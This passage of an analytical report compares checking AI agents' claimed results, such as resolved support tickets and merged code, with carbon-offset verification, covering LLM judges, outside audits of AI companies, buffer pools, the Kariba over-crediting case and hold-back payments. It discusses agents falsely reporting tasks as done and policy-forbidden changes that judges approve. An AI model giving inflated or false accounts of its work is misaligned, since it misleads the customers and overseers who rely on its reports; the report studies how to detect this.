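Advani's judges were fairly old models. In November, Im (2026) tried a newer one in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*. Im ran 2,160 airline and retail conversations from tau2-bench with two older agents, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini. A small judge that read each transcript twice gave the same verdict 98.2 percent of the time, but it agreed with state scoring, which compares the final database with the correct one, in 56.2 percent of conversations. Running a judge twice is therefore a poor test of whether its verdict is right.

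Two people then labelled 120 of the conversations without seeing any automatic verdict. In 11, the agent made a change that the company's policy forbade, such as cancelling a ticket that the customer had no right to cancel. In 55, the agent did everything correctly.

| Evaluator | Forbidden changes it approved (of 11) | Correct conversations it rejected (of 55) | Agreement with people on whether the task was done correctly |
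|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini as judge | 10 | 1 | 60% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol as judge | 6 | 11 | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy document | 0 | 40 | 58% |
| Rule: should the database have changed, and did it? | 0 | 2 | 77% |
| State scoring | 0 | 9 | 82% |

The percentages are weighted to represent all 2,160 conversations. When given the policy, the stronger judge caught every forbidden change but also rejected nearly three quarters of the correct conversations. A company that switched to this judge would go from over-crediting agents' work to underpaying for it.

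The simple rule's perfect score on forbidden changes partly reflects how Im defined the 11 cases. One criterion was that a change had occurred where the task called for none, which is exactly what the rule detects. The rule can't tell a correct booking from a booking for the wrong day, and it missed 25 cases in which the agent made an expected change with the wrong content or at the wrong time. But it still matched the human labels about as well as the best judge, at almost no cost. A company could use it by listing in advance which kinds of request should change the database. Like OverclaimBench's check for unread files, the rule relies on a record of what happened rather than a model's impression of the conversation.

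The human labels are also imperfect. Im and a colleague assigned them, and the two often disagreed about whether the agent had followed the policy. The result for policy compliance is therefore weak, but the judges' tendency to approve failures appeared in comparisons with both the human labels and state scoring.

A company can try to correct for a judge's mistakes if back-checks have measured them:

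true success rate = (share the judge passed − *f*) / (1 − *f* − *g*)

*f* is the share of real failures that the judge passes, and *g* is the share of real successes that it rejects. Measured against state scoring, Im's small judge passed 92.3 percent of failures and rejected 1.5 percent of successes. It passed 95.6 percent of all conversations, from which the formula correctly estimates a success rate of about 53 percent. But the formula's denominator is only about 0.06, so if the judge's overall pass rate were one percentage point higher, the estimate would rise by about 16 points. With *f* and *g* both at 10 percent, the same change would raise it by 1.25 points. A judge that passes nearly everything provides too little information for the correction to be useful.

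Model reviewers can do better when they can inspect the work. In *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026), Zhang, Zhu and colleagues gave a separate model the task and access to the agent's live workspace. The reviewer could run its own checks there, and it sent its findings back to the agent. Across seven coding models, the four versions of this review raised average success on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, by 5.9 to 9.5 percentage points and increased the cost by 13 to 25 percent. Telling the agents at the start to check their own work added only 1.2 to 3.3 points.

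This test was about improving work, not deciding whether to pay for it. Payment should depend on a different reviewer's judgment, or at least on human back-checks of a random sample. Like the second grader described earlier, whoever does this review should give the agent no feedback beforehand.

### Who chooses the auditors of AI companies

AI developers are now also arranging outside audits. These audits mainly cover safety and security, not how many tickets an agent resolved, but they raise the same questions about who picks and pays the auditor.

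*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) calls for auditors to verify companies' claims using deep access to non-public information. It sets out four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice. At the fourth, which isn't yet feasible, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. To protect auditors' independence, the paper recommends disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors, and standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. It also calls for a separate body that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and for research into other ways of paying auditors.

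Anthropic has adopted part of this. In October it announced that it had started giving a team from METR, a nonprofit evaluator, employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic can't veto what METR's six evaluators publish, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), though the company can still redact confidential material.

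The first results show both the value and the limits of these terms. METR spent eleven weeks, from mid-August to late October, studying how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It took no payment but received free use of Anthropic's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models in question had been low. But it publicly disagreed with the company, calling it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

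METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers move faster. That may well be true, but outsiders have to trust METR's conclusion without seeing most of the evidence for it.

An earlier review had worse formal terms but no redactions. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) or cut any part of it, and did neither. But those evaluators had seen only the company's internal report, so they had less confidential information to reveal. Evaluators with more access will usually have more to leave out, so the number of redactions is a poor measure of independence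 by itself.

OpenAI announced similar arrangements in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each publishes its own findings within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, have also told the White House they will "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026. The pledge is voluntary and sets no date for the auditors to finish, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026).

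| Arrangement | Who selects the verifier | Who pays | Who rechecks the findings | Who can redact the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, ordinary system | The plant | The plant | Hardly anyone | No formal right, but the plant could refuse to pay for a bad report |
| Gujarat, experiment | Random assignment | Central fund, flat fee | Engineering colleges, 20% of readings | The plant lost its hold over the auditor's pay |
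| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic, with METR's agreement | No payment, but free use of models | No set procedure | Anthropic, but METR can disclose that it did |
| White House pledge | Each company | Not stated, presumably each company | Not stated | Not stated |

Under METR's arrangement, the company pays no fee but still chooses its verifier. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff and too many social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic can end the access whenever it likes. METR acknowledges the social ties. Its public disagreement with Anthropic is evidence that it doesn't simply approve what the company writes, but one disagreement doesn't show what would happen if a finding threatened a major product.

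The White House pledge, as written, looks more like Gujarat's ordinary system, since each company hires its own auditor. A government could instead assign auditors and pay them from a fund that all the companies pay into. It would also have to protect them from political pressure. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials at the US government's AI testing centre, a supposedly independent part of the Commerce Department, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

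### Does the buyer want to know?

One objection is that agents need fewer of these safeguards because their customers want the work done. An offset buyer wants many credits at a low price, and as Coglianese points out in the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy interview, everyone in that market gains when there are more of them. A false credit doesn't disrupt the buyer's own business, whereas a company whose agent falsely reports issuing a refund will hear from an angry customer.

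This difference should make agent vendors more careful about claims that a customer can easily disprove. The buyer who checked 100 of Zendesk's "resolved" tickets by hand had a reason to do so that few offset buyers share. But complaints mostly reveal work that the agent didn't do, rather than a bad baseline, because no customer complains about a ticket that the staff would have resolved anyway.

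Checking also has to be worth its cost. In the example with 800 billed resolutions and 650 real ones, the overcharge at $0.99 each is $148.50 a month. Calling 100 silent customers for ten minutes each would take almost 17 hours of staff time, which probably costs more. The calls are worth making only if the company cares about the 150 people who still have a problem, for instance because they may leave.

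The objection fails most clearly when the person who receives the report also benefits from a high number. Suppose a head of support persuaded the board to buy an agent by promising that it would resolve 70 percent of tickets. The vendor reports 72 percent, but an audit might find 60 percent. The company would benefit from knowing this, but the head of support would have to pay for the audit from the department's budget and then explain the result.

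A middleman can have the same incentive. If an outsourcing firm charges its client $3 for each resolved ticket and pays the agent's vendor $0.99, it earns $2.01 on every ticket falsely marked as resolved. The firm is the vendor's customer, but it has even less reason to complain than an offset buyer. Only the client loses, and it may see nothing but the firm's own report.

In both cases, whoever bears the loss should commission the audit. The outsourcing firm's client could add a contractual right to inspect the original ticket records and choose the auditor. Inside a company, the finance department could draw a verifier at random from a short list, pay a fixed fee from a central budget, and receive the findings at the same time as the head of support. Finance is a poor choice to commission the audit, though, if it has already told investors how much the agent will save.

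## Check that the result lasts, hold back part of the credit, and settle the account

Even an independent verifier can confirm only that a result holds on the day of the check. A forest standing in June may burn in August, and a customer whose problem an agent solved on Monday may report the same problem on Friday. The auditor needs to know how long the result is supposed to last, and someone has to choose that period. California law requires carbon offsets to be "permanent" but doesn't define the word. The state's regulator takes it to mean at least 100 years, according to *California's forest carbon offsets buffer pool is severely undercapitalized*, a study led by CarbonPlan, a nonprofit that analyses climate programmes. A support contract might require a solved problem to stay solved for 30 days.

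A reversal is the later loss of a result, which differs from never having achieved it. Suppose a registry credits a project with saving 100 hectares of forest. If fire then destroys 40 of them, the project did save those hectares for a while, and the registry can cover the loss from its buffer. If a review instead finds that nobody would have cleared those 40 hectares even without the project, the credits for them were wrong from the start, and the remedy is a true-up, a later correction of credits already issued.

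A reopened support ticket can mean either that a real result didn't last or that the reported success was false. The customer's bank may have returned a refund a week after the agent issued it, or the agent may never have issued one. The payment system's records will usually show which happened. The auditor should deduct each failure only once, so a false success that the first check has already removed shouldn't count again when the customer complains.

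### How California sized its buffer

A buffer works like insurance. Each project pays in a share of its credits, and the registry cancels one for every tonne that any project later loses. The share should cover the loss expected over the whole period, with some margin for bad luck. If a forest faces several independent risks, which on average would take shares *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on of its carbon, the expected loss is:

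buffer share = 1 − (1 − *r*₁)(1 − *r*₂)(1 − *r*₃)…

California's current rules set aside 2 to 4 percent of a forest project's credits for wildfire, 3 percent for disease and insects, 3 percent for other natural disasters, and 1 to 9 percent for financial and management risks such as bankruptcy. With the lowest figure for each, the formula gives a minimum contribution of 8.7 percent (1 − 0.98 × 0.97 × 0.97 × 0.99), and the maximum is 19.2 percent.

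The CarbonPlan researchers knew of no analysis that justified these percentages. A wildfire share of 4 percent has to last a century, so it covers an average loss of 0.04 percent a year, equivalent to the whole forest burning once every 2,500 years.

Wildfire used up the fire share in about a decade. The estimates below are all CarbonPlan's, the later two from CarbonPlan (2023) and from Badgley (2025), in *California’s forest offset program has a reporting problem*:

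| Date of estimate | Share of the buffer lost to wildfire | Share set aside for 100 years of wildfire |
|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | Nearly 20% | 19% |
| November 2023 | Nearly a third | About 20% |
| September 2025 | Almost 40% | 20% |

The buffer still holds plenty of credits. The California Air Resources Board's *Linked California and Québec Cap-and-Invest Programs Compliance Instrument Report* (2026) lists 27.9 million on 2 July 2026, slightly fewer than the 28.3 million reported in September 2025. The regulator can use any of them to cover any kind of loss, so the buffer can survive heavy fires if other losses are lower than expected. But they may not be. The 2022 analysis estimated that a single tree disease, sudden oak death, could use up all the credits set aside for disease and insects.

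A steady balance can also hide losses. New projects add credits, but each one is another forest to insure. Badgley points out that the 2025 balance left out losses from the Lionshead Fire, which burned through a project in Oregon in 2020. Counting them would have lowered the total by roughly 10 percent. Owners have 23 months to report a loss. The regulator and the registry said that the owner had reported this one properly and that technical reasons had kept the information from the public, but nobody had published the figure five years after the fire.

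In July, *The 2026 fire season has officially begun for California forest offset projects* (Badgley, 2026) described fires in two more projects. One had already burned over half of the Opal Mountain project in Oregon and would probably take more than 500,000 credits from the buffer, about 2 percent of what remained. Badgley expected the other project to lose at least as much. The same drought and lightning storm had started both fires, which is a problem for any buffer sized on average losses, because many projects may need to draw on it at once.

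UC Santa Barbara's *Carbon markets underestimate the risks U.S. forests face from climate change*, a summary of research published in *Nature*, reports that buffers for the Californian programme's existing projects would have to be about six times larger to cover a century of expected losses. If only the part of the buffer for natural risks, now 8 to 10 percent of credits, grew that much, a typical project would have to set aside about half its credits, and many projects would no longer be worth running. Basing each project's contribution on its own forest's risk would be fairer, since the researchers found that parts of Idaho, Arizona and other western states have at least an 80 percent chance of a wildfire reversal within a century, while other regions have little risk. Washington Department of Ecology's *Chapter 173-446 WAC*, a set of rules the state proposed in January 2026, includes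 a map of wildfire and disease contributions by location.

California may change its rules too. Its regulator must report to the legislature on offsets by 31 December 2026, according to slides by Mason (2026) for a Climate Center webinar.

### Kariba's missing correction

California's buffer was too small for the losses it was designed to cover. At the Kariba project in Zimbabwe, the error was in the baseline, and the rules had a separate remedy for that.

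Carbon Green Investments, the developer, promised to reduce deforestation on almost 2 million acres around Lake Kariba. South Pole, a carbon company it hired, handled the carbon accounting and sold the credits. The project used an older Verra methodology, VM0009, under which a developer later compares its forecast for the reference area with the actual deforestation there. If the forecast was too high, the project earns fewer credits in later periods to make up the difference.

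Verra suspended the project in October 2023, after an article in *The New Yorker*, and published its review of the carbon accounting in September 2025. Deforestation in the reference area had been far below the forecast. This is what had happened to the 42.0 million credits that auditors had verified:

| Status of the credits | Millions |
|---|---|
| Issued, and backed by the revised baseline | 11.6 |
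| Issued in excess, and already retired by buyers | 10.3 |
| Issued in excess, but not yet retired | 4.9 |
| Verified but never issued | 10.1 |
| Paid into Verra's buffer | 5.0 |

The developer had therefore received 26.8 million credits, of which 15.2 million were excess, an over-crediting ratio of 2.3. The true excess may be larger. REDD-Monitor's *15.2 million fake carbon credits were sold from the Kariba REDD project* cites South Pole's satellite-based estimate of 27 million excess credits and criticizes Verra for not explaining the difference.

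Under the rules, the excess should have been deducted from Kariba's future credits. But Carbon Green Investments withdrew the project from the registry in 2024, during the review, so there were no future credits to deduct it from.

The rules had given developers a reason to leave. Suppose a project receives 100 credits a year for ten years, and a review then finds that it earned only 40 a year, so it has received 600 too many. If it keeps earning 40 a year, it will have nothing to sell for the 15 years it takes to make up the excess, but it will still have to pay its staff and auditors. Badgley, Allen and Chay (2025), in *Verra doesn’t have a good solution for excess crediting*, argue that this encourages developers to collect excess credits early and then walk away. Nobody has shown that Carbon Green Investments left for that reason, but a developer that wanted to escape the debt could have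 done the same.

Verra asked the developer to buy 15.2 million credits from other projects and cancel them, and invited anyone holding unused excess credits to give them up. It said it would delete the 10.1 million unissued credits and cancel the 5.0 million in the buffer, on the cautious assumption that the project might already have suffered reversals. It planned to keep tracking deforestation there and to cancel more buffer credits if losses exceeded that amount. Credits that buyers had already used would stay valid. Volkswagen, for example, had retired more than a million Kariba credits, according to Trellis' *Volkswagen and TotalEnergies face risks over ‘limbo’ carbon credits* (2025).

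South Pole maintains that it applied the methodology correctly. Its *Response to Verra’s update on its Section 6 review into Kariba REDD+* (2025) adds that the company never had a stake in the project and had asked Verra to cancel the 2.5 million credits it still held. Its *Response to Verra’s final update on its Section 6 review* (2026) argues that the true-up would have corrected the excess if the project hadn't been allowed to withdraw.

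The developer, Carbon Green Investments, blamed Verra. In a letter quoted by REDD-Monitor, the company wrote that the credits had passed five audits and that it was "not sure why Verra did not pick up any anomaly". It asked for the data behind the review and for compensation to be frozen until it received the data.

These accounts are mostly consistent. South Pole could have followed the methodology and still produced a forecast that was far too high, and five audits could have approved it for the reasons the previous section described. Carbon Green Investments reasonably asked for the data, since Verra wanted it to pay for millions of credits. But none of this replaces the 10.3 million excess credits that buyers had already used. Badgley and colleagues estimated that even the cheapest replacements would cost about $37 million, while Verra had less than $24 million in net assets.

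Verra could have used its buffer, which held 72 million credits, but it refused, telling Trellis that the buffer "was never designed to compensate for over-issuance of credits". The objection is fair, because the buffer insures other projects against fire, and using it to cover one developer's bad baseline would leave their forests less protected. But if the developer doesn't pay, no one else is obliged to compensate the buyers. Neither Verra nor South Pole mentioned repayment in its June 2026 statement.

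Verra had asked the project's original auditors to look again at allegations about trophy hunting, missing money and benefits for local people, but after the withdrawal they could no longer gather new evidence. They could only reread what they had collected years earlier, and they found no evidence that the project had broken the rules.

### Hold the money before a correction is needed

Verra could cancel the 15.1 million Kariba credits that it hadn't issued or that were in its buffer, but it could only ask for the return of the 15.2 million excess credits it had issued. A company paying for an agent's work is in the same position, so it should hold back enough money to cover a correction before it knows whether one will be needed.

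Many contracts would instead correct an overpayment by reducing the next invoice. That works while the vendor expects more business, but the more a vendor owes, the more reason it has to leave. The customer can also accidentally lose the correction by switching vendors. If it discovers in June that the agent's results were inflated and moves to a competitor in July, it will have no August invoice to reduce.

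A hold-back avoids this if the contract settles a few details at the start:

- A third party holds the money, so neither side can keep it just by refusing to cooperate.
- The auditor's final count decides how much of it the vendor gets, on a fixed date, even if the contract has ended.
- Both sides keep the logs and ticket records until then, and the auditor can still contact customers.
- If the auditor doesn't report on time, the vendor gets the money.

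The last rule protects an honest vendor from a customer that delays the audit to avoid paying. It also gives the customer a reason to make sure the auditor finishes.

A hold-back of ordinary size can't make up for a very bad baseline. Kariba had put 12 percent of its verified credits into the buffer, but 57 percent of the credits it received were excess. A hold-back large enough to cover an error like that would leave most vendors unable to meet their costs while they waited for the money. It is better to estimate the baseline from a holdout before the first payment and use the hold-back for later failures and smaller corrections.

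### Do agents' results last?

The best evidence comes from software, where public records show when someone changes a piece of code and sometimes why. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) examines merged changes by five coding agents in popular open-source projects and looks for later changes that fixed them. A later change was a candidate if it came within 30 days, was labelled as a fix and edited at least one of the same files. People and a model judge then decided whether it corrected a problem the earlier change had introduced.

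Over the same period, 3.68 percent of the agents' changes needed a verified fix within 30 days, compared with 2.34 percent of the human ones. Within the same projects, the odds of needing such a fix were 1.62 times as high for the agents' changes (95 percent confidence interval: 1.10 to 2.39). The agents' code was therefore less reliable, although more than 95 percent of their changes had no verified fix in that time.

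Of all the agents' changes, 22.9 percent had a candidate fix but only 4.5 percent had a verified one. An auditor who counted every later fix to the same file as a failure would have overstated the problem fivefold.

The same agent that made the original change submitted about 70 percent of the verified fixes. A customer who pays for every merged change could therefore pay for both the fault and the repair. The changes date from December 2024 to July 2025, so the rates may be quite different for today's agents.

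Other researchers have measured how long code stays unchanged. *Will It Survive?* (2026), the most encouraging of these studies for agents, followed 648,959 lines of code in 215 open-source projects. It found a hazard ratio of 0.83 when every merged change had equal weight, which means that, at any given time, developers were about 17 percent less likely to modify a surviving line written by an agent than one written by a person.

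That finding doesn't contradict the higher rate of fixes. Developers may leave a line alone because it works or because nobody uses it, and they may rewrite good code when a customer wants a new feature. For a payment audit, the number of faults someone had to correct is usually more relevant than the number of lines changed.

Survival rates also depend heavily on how researchers count. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, reanalysed 854,139 lines of code in 88 ways. Code from agents that work under a developer's supervision, mostly GitHub Copilot, tended to last longer than human code, and the choice of method mainly affected how much longer. The results for Devin, which works more independently, varied much more with the method. When the researchers treated every line as independent, 15 of 22 analyses found that developers modified Devin's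 code sooner than human code. When they allowed for lines in the same project changing together, only 3 did, no more than when they shuffled the labels at random.

The second approach is more sensible. A developer's deletion of a 1,000-line file is one decision, not 1,000 separate failures. Similarly, a single software update might reopen 200 tickets at a support desk on the same day.

Code can also keep working while it gets harder to change. *SlopCodeBench* (2026) tests this by giving an agent a series of new requirements and making it extend its own earlier code each time. For example, a code search program that only matches text patterns may pass every test until it has to recognize the code's structure, and then the agent has to rewrite it. A customer who expects to keep developing a program could include one later change in the audit and measure how long it takes.

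### Set the waiting period from past failures

In forests, nobody can wait 100 years to see how often a reversal occurs. A company can learn how quickly an agent's results fail from a few months of its own records. Suppose it follows 1,000 confirmed resolutions for 90 days:

| Days since resolution | Tickets reopened so far | Share of the 90-day total |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 60 | 50% |
| 14 | 80 | 67% |
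| 30 | 100 | 83% |
| 60 | 115 | 96% |
| 90 | 120 | 100% |

If the company settles the account after a week, it will miss half the failures. After 30 days it will miss 20 out of 120, but waiting another 60 days to catch those may cost the vendor more than they are worth. A reasonable compromise is to pay most of the money at 30 days and release the rest at 90. Code may need longer, particularly if customers won't use it until the next release. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that half the fixes in the first month came in the first week, but they didn't look beyond 30 days, so we can't tell from their data when the failures stop.

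Recent tickets haven't had time to fail, so counting them all as successes makes the reopening rate look too low. Suppose 60 of 1,000 tickets reopen in the first week, which leaves 940. The company has followed half of those for only a week. It has followed the other 470 for 30 days, and 20 of them reopened after the first week. Adding up the failures gives 80 out of 1,000, or 8 percent. But a ticket has a 940/1,000 chance of lasting the first week and then a 450/470 chance of lasting until day 30. Multiplying these gives 90 percent, so the estimated reopening rate is 10 percent. This is the Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use when some patients have joined a study recently.

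Human work fails too, so the check on whether results last needs its own baseline. In Takerngsaksiri and colleagues' figures, about 37 of every 1,000 agent changes needed a fix within a month, compared with about 23 of every 1,000 human changes. Deducting all 37 would blame the agent for many failures that would have happened anyway. The company should track the holdout's resolved tickets for as long as it tracks the agent's, and use the same rule to decide whether a ticket has reopened.

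### One complete account

Suppose an agent receives 1,250 tickets and reports resolving 1,000. An auditor checks a random 200 of those reports and confirms 170, or 85 percent, which implies that about 850 are real. The company's staff handle a random holdout of tickets, and the auditor, applying the same standard, finds that they resolved 52 percent. The staff would therefore have resolved about 650 of the agent's 1,250 tickets, so the agent's gain is about 200.

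Two deductions remain. The first is for the 30 more of their own tickets that other staff would have resolved if they hadn't spent time on tickets the agent passed to them. The second is for tickets that reopen within 30 days. Ten percent do, whether the agent or the staff resolved them, so 85 of the agent's 850 reopen, compared with 65 of the 650 that the staff would have resolved. The second deduction is the difference of 20 tickets.

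| Step | Tickets | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reported as resolved | 1,000 | The agent's own record |
| Confirmed as resolved | 850 | Check of 200 reports |
| Resolved without the agent | −650 | Random holdout |
| Gain before deductions | 200 | |
| Displaced work | −30 | Other staff's results |
| Excess reopenings by day 30 | −20 | Follow-up of both groups |
| Credited result | 150 | |
| Paid at day 30 | 120 | |
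| Held back until day 90 | 30 | |

The over-crediting ratio for the agent's original report is 1,000 / 150, or 6.7. Most of the difference comes from the baseline, since the holdout removed 650 tickets and the check of individual reports removed only 150.

The hold-back is 20 percent of the credited result, or 30 tickets. If another 2 percent of tickets reopen between days 30 and 90, as in the earlier table, that will be 17 of the agent's tickets and 13 of the staff's. The company would deduct the excess of 4 from the hold-back and pay for the other 26. The hold-back is much larger than this expected loss because many of the agent's solutions could fail at once, for instance if they all depend on the same outside service.

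A vendor wouldn't accept its usual price on these terms. At $0.99 per reported resolution, it would have charged $990 for the month. To earn the same from 150 additional resolutions, it would have to charge $6.60 each. The company might be happy to pay that, since its staff would otherwise have left those problems unsolved. The new terms are better because the vendor can't earn more by taking over tickets that the staff would have resolved anyway.

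### How accurate the account is

The auditor checked only a sample, so the 85 percent is uncertain. The usual 95 percent margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15 / 200) ≈ 0.05, or 5 percentage points

This slightly overstates the error, because the auditor checked a fifth of a fixed list of reports. Allowing for that reduces the margin to about 4.4 points.

With the rounder figure, the true number of resolved tickets is between 800 and 900, so the agent's gain is between 150 and 250 before deductions and between 100 and 200 after them. A 6 percent error in the number of resolved tickets becomes a 33 percent error in the credit, because subtracting the baseline of 650 tickets and the deductions makes the total smaller but leaves the error just as large. Forest credits are sensitive to their baselines for the same reason.

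The holdout has its own error. If it contains 500 tickets, the margin on 52 percent is about 4.4 points, or 55 of the agent's 1,250 tickets. This error is independent of the 50-ticket error from checking the agent's reports, so together they come to √(50² + 55²), or about 74 tickets. The credited result is then between 76 and 224 tickets, before counting any error in the deductions. Checking 500 reports instead of 200 would cut the error from that check by more than half, but the combined error would still be about 59 tickets. To get much below that, the company would also need a larger holdout.

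A cautious customer might pay only for the lower end of the range. If the customer considered just the error in the check of reports, it would credit 100 tickets instead of 150. Sampling error would then cause an overpayment in about one audit in 40, if nothing else is wrong. The vendor would also have a reason to support larger samples, because a narrower range would raise its payment.

But every month, an honest vendor would lose a third of what it had earned. The loss would be proportionally larger on small contracts. With a fifth as many tickets and a fifth as many checks, the agent's result would be 30 and the margin would be 22, so the vendor would get credit for only 8. It would probably raise its prices or avoid small customers, even if its agent worked just as well for them.

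The lower bound also doesn't protect against bias. Suppose the company accidentally put its hardest tickets in the holdout, and the staff would really have resolved 60 percent of the agent's tickets. The real gain before deductions would be 100, which is below the cautious figure of 150. The forest baselines described earlier were biased in this way, and a deduction for sampling error wouldn't have corrected them.

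For a contract that lasts a year, paying for the central estimate is usually fairer. Random errors in the monthly checks partly cancel out, so a margin of error of 50 tickets a month shrinks to about 14 when averaged over 12 months. For a single large payment, the company could pay for the lower bound of 100 tickets now and hold back payment for the other 50, a third of the total, until the auditor has checked more reports and confirmed the result.
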